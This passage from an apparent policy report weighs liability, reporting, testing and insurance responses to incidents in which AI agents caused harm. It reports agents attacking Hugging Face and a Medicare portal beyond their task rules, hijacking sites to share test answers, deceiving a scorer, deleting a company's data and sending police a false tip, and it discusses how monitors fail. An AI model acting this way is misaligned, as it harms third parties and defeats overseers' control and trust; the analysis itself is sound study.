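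Even if Newport is right, agents would probably fail the other conditions, because coding agents are in common use and the damage they have done has mostly been to data. Strict liability for agents would therefore probably require a new statute. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt one. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

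### Newport's proposal and design defects

Newport wants regulators to put "strong constraints" on systems that prompt a language model in a loop, and to enforce them with "stringent liability standards" for any illegal or damaging activity. He doesn't specify the constraints, but they might include a limit on how long an agent can run before a person checks it, or a ban on leaving one unattended with hacking tools.

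A rule covering every agent that runs in a loop would be too broad. An assistant that spends the night sorting someone's notes runs in a loop, but it can't do much harm if it can't send or delete anything. Lawmakers could tie the limits to what an agent can access and how long it runs unsupervised. That would be a better rule, but adopting it would mean accepting much of the negligence explanation, because the rule would treat access and lack of supervision as the sources of danger.

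Product liability would let courts judge designs case by case. The usual American test for a design defect asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, an obvious alternative is a harness that requires approval before deletions, since such harnesses exist and cost little. Showing that the loop itself is defective would be much harder. Newport would need an alternative that does a similar job at a reasonable cost, and developers would reply, as his readers did, that a system in which a person approves every step can't do that job.

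The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, might offer him another route. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would also allow claims that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term it doesn't define. In existing law, the term describes products so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them, such as exploding cigars. Newport comes close to saying this about unattended hacking agents, but it would be hard to argue this about coding agents that millions of people find useful.

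The bill would also let a court infer a defect without identifying it, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and didn't result solely from other causes. This would help a victim who can show that an agent deleted a database but can't find the fault in the model.

A court must also accept that an agent is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court let a design-defect claim against a chatbot app go ahead on that basis, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would classify the most advanced models as products by statute. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the companies at fault and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

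The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even without proof that it was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if a company refuses.

But the directive would have helped few of the victims in these incidents. Only individuals can claim under it, and they can't be compensated for losing data they use for work. PocketOS and Hugging Face would have got nothing, and a freelance designer who lost a drive full of client files probably wouldn't have either. Product liability is also a poor fit for incidents in companies' own tests. OpenAI, for example, had never sold its internal research model.

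### Ferguson and the intent problem

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, he also claimed that when companies said a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

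That claim doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the task's rules excluded what the agents did and many of the agents acknowledged this. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a construction company can be responsible for a crane that swings the wrong way even if nobody directed it that way.

California had already adopted part of this position. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Allowing evidence about foreseeability leaves a large gap, because autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers don't foresee, as the California Assembly Committee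 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) points out. A company can still argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI would do, although each incident it discloses weakens that argument.

Ferguson's remarks aren't law, and his record suggests a narrower rule than they imply. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could generate fake reviews. In Brinsa's summary, he held a provider responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use its product illegally. Under a similar rule for agents, a company that directed a hacking test would be more likely to be liable than one that only supplied a capable model. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to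 consumers*.

The FTC has begun investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and plans to demand information from METR. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. He also thinks the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September, which President Trump had called only "morally binding".

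Criminal law fits these incidents less well. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer, and in a runaway incident, by definition, no person intended the access. Newport nonetheless writes that OpenAI built a system "which committed a felony". Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable for it today.

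Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said executives might go to prison. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research company World Wide Worx, told Mawson that only serious consequences "like jail time" would work.

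*United States v. Park* (1975) is a precedent for punishing executives who intended no wrongdoing. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250, though, and prison would be a much harsher penalty for failing to know something.

The words "should have known" would matter in a case like OpenAI's, in which leaders restarted the tests without learning what their staff had discovered about the message board. Executives who risked prosecution would have a strong reason to ask what their staff had found, but they might also have a reason to discourage written warnings or keep outside investigators away. If careful companies have incidents too, the threat of prison prevents fewer incidents, unless running the agent at all counts as careless.

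### Reporting rules

Lawsuits depend on victims who know what happened and want to sue. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). In May, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers, and OpenAI didn't disclose this until outside researchers discovered it.

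California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

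The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents did try to deceive a scorer, so a lawyer could argue that the last category applies, but MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but it uses similar thresholds, so the shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that fall below them.

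The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, including serious harm to property, without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market and exempts much of the research and testing that comes before release, so it is unclear how far it applies to an unreleased model that escapes during a test.

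In November, Information Age reported that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal. Requiring the company whose agent broke in to tell the victim would address the three-month delay most directly. Australia's existing data breach scheme puts the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, and the government couldn't report a breach it didn't know about.

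The US federal government may override some of the state laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, calls for a single national framework, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The order also required the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies when developers alter a model's outputs to satisfy state rules. The FTC's July 2026 draft, described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), concerns the accuracy of outputs and has little to do with runaway agents.

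Congress can override state AI laws, and at least two draft bills would do so in part. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year block on state laws about AI development, as Mollenkamp reports for CQ-Roll Call. That would probably suspend SB 53, but its effect on AB 316 is less clear because AB 316 only limits what defendants can argue in court. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a draft that would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would also override certain state AI rules but let states keep more protective ones.

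In October the administration was still relying on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". A White House group has also told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing. If Congress suspends the state reporting laws and relies on lawsuits instead, victims may find it harder to learn that they have a case.

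### Testing models and investigating causes

If trained tendencies are a main cause, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model comes too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a model that only OpenAI could use. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked the Senate to require evaluations during development and internal use, and to make companies preserve their agents' reasoning traces. SB 53 does part of this by requiring large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't set a standard that a model has to meet before the company uses it internally.

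Such a standard would be hard to write because the same model might meet it in one set-up and fail it in another. A regulator could give a model impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and count how often it left the permitted scope. But OpenAI found that a different harness and prompt could cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold. The rule would therefore have to specify the set-up, and a company that later changed its prompts or tools would need to test again.

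METR proposes investigating serious incidents more deeply. By the time it published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, the group had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July attack, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, inquiries into the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these inquiries to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

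To answer this, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. That experiment could show whether OpenAI's model learned to probe its surroundings or had simply become capable enough to do so. It would be expensive because it means retraining a model, although using a smaller model might provide a partial answer.

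METR's own inquiry in August had little of this access. OpenAI told the investigators that even its researchers could no longer run the internal research model, according to a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Companies are not obliged to offer more access, although a statute could require it. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so it suggests shorter ones first to establish basic facts.

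The most drastic remedy is to develop new models more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked the Senate to slow the race to automate AI research and to move computing power away from it. Competition law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Some companies have asked for exemptions, but FTC Chair Ferguson doubts their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers.

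How much a slowdown in AI development would help depends on what causes the incidents. It would give researchers time to find out what training teaches models, and security teams time to catch up. But if the agent loop is the problem, companies could spend the extra time running the same kind of agent.

### Small developers and harm too large to pay for

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose the company in the earlier example is worth only $24 million. Under strict liability, the monitor lowers its expected payout from 5% to 1% of $24 million, which saves $960,000. The monitor costs $1 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying the monitor frees the company from liability, which saves 5% of $24 million, or $1.2 million, so it buys the monitor. For small companies, strict liability can therefore lead to less care than negligence.

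Requiring insurance would restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would charge roughly $5 million without the monitor and $1 million with it. But the requirement might also drive small developers out of the market, including ones whose agents could never do that much damage. According to the Future of Life Institute, large developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or repair the underlying model. The institute's strict liability proposal would spare most small companies because it would cover only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

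Trout and colleagues argue that insurers aren't ready for this. Most of the risk from agents falls under policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced for it, and insurers have started to exclude it. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because the technology changes quickly. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten losses a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the customers use one model with the same hidden fault, there could instead be a 1% chance that they all lose in the same year. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion to cover the claims if that happens.

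For still larger disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer jointly owned by the leading developers. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. They carry private insurance, pay into a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed it, and have a legal cap on their total liability. A cap makes an industry insurable, but the public bears the risk above it, which weakens the industry's incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

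Weil has proposed charging companies before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages for accidents they can afford. If one in 1,000 accidents of some type would be a $1 trillion catastrophe, the company responsible for any of the others would owe an extra $1 billion. This would give companies a reason to prevent harm they could never pay for. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the extra damages tenfold.

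None of these rules helps a victim who can't identify the defendant. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that corporate liability doesn't cover agents with no owner. Agents whose owner nobody can identify may be a more common problem. Hugging Face could see what the July attackers were doing, but it had no standard way to trace them to OpenAI from the traffic.

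*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to a customer's account when its model runs on a vendor's computers. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, into something the agent will read. The harness passes the phrase to the model, and the vendor searches its logs for it within a short time window. In tests, this was almost perfectly reliable when operators weren't trying to hide. Operators can remove the phrase by rewriting incoming text, so the method also uses features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone.

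The method doesn't work on an agent whose model runs on its owner's machine. It also relies on vendors keeping detailed logs of what customers' agents read, and on strict control over who may search those logs.

### Measures that don't depend on the cause

Some measures would help whichever explanation is right, while the case for others depends heavily on it.

| Measure | If the loop is the main cause | If carelessness is | If trained tendencies are |
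|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage from a bad step | Supplies a precaution that companies skipped | Limits what a cheating agent can reach |
| Monitoring | Catches runs that have drifted | Lets staff step in sooner | Catches cheating and records evidence of it |
| Disclosure | Shows whether careful companies have incidents too | Warns others and exposes ignored warnings | Reveals habits that several models share |
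| Limits on unsupervised loops | Remove the cause | Burden careful companies needlessly | Reduce harm but leave the tendency |
| Personal penalties | Help only if running the loop is an offence | Have their strongest case | Help only if executives can control what training teaches |
| Alignment tests before internal use | Help little | Are one precaution among several | Find the problem before it does harm |
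| Slower development | Helps only if companies change the design | Gives security time to improve | Gives researchers time to correct training |

The first three measures are also fairly cheap, and regulators could require them before anyone settles the argument about causes. They aren't foolproof. Monitoring needs someone with the authority to stop a run, and a monitor can accept the same bad reasoning as the agent it watches.

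Disclosure could also help settle the argument if companies had to report, along with their accidents, how many hours their agents ran, what the agents could access and who was watching them. Regulators could then compare incident rates between careful and careless companies, and between older and newer models.
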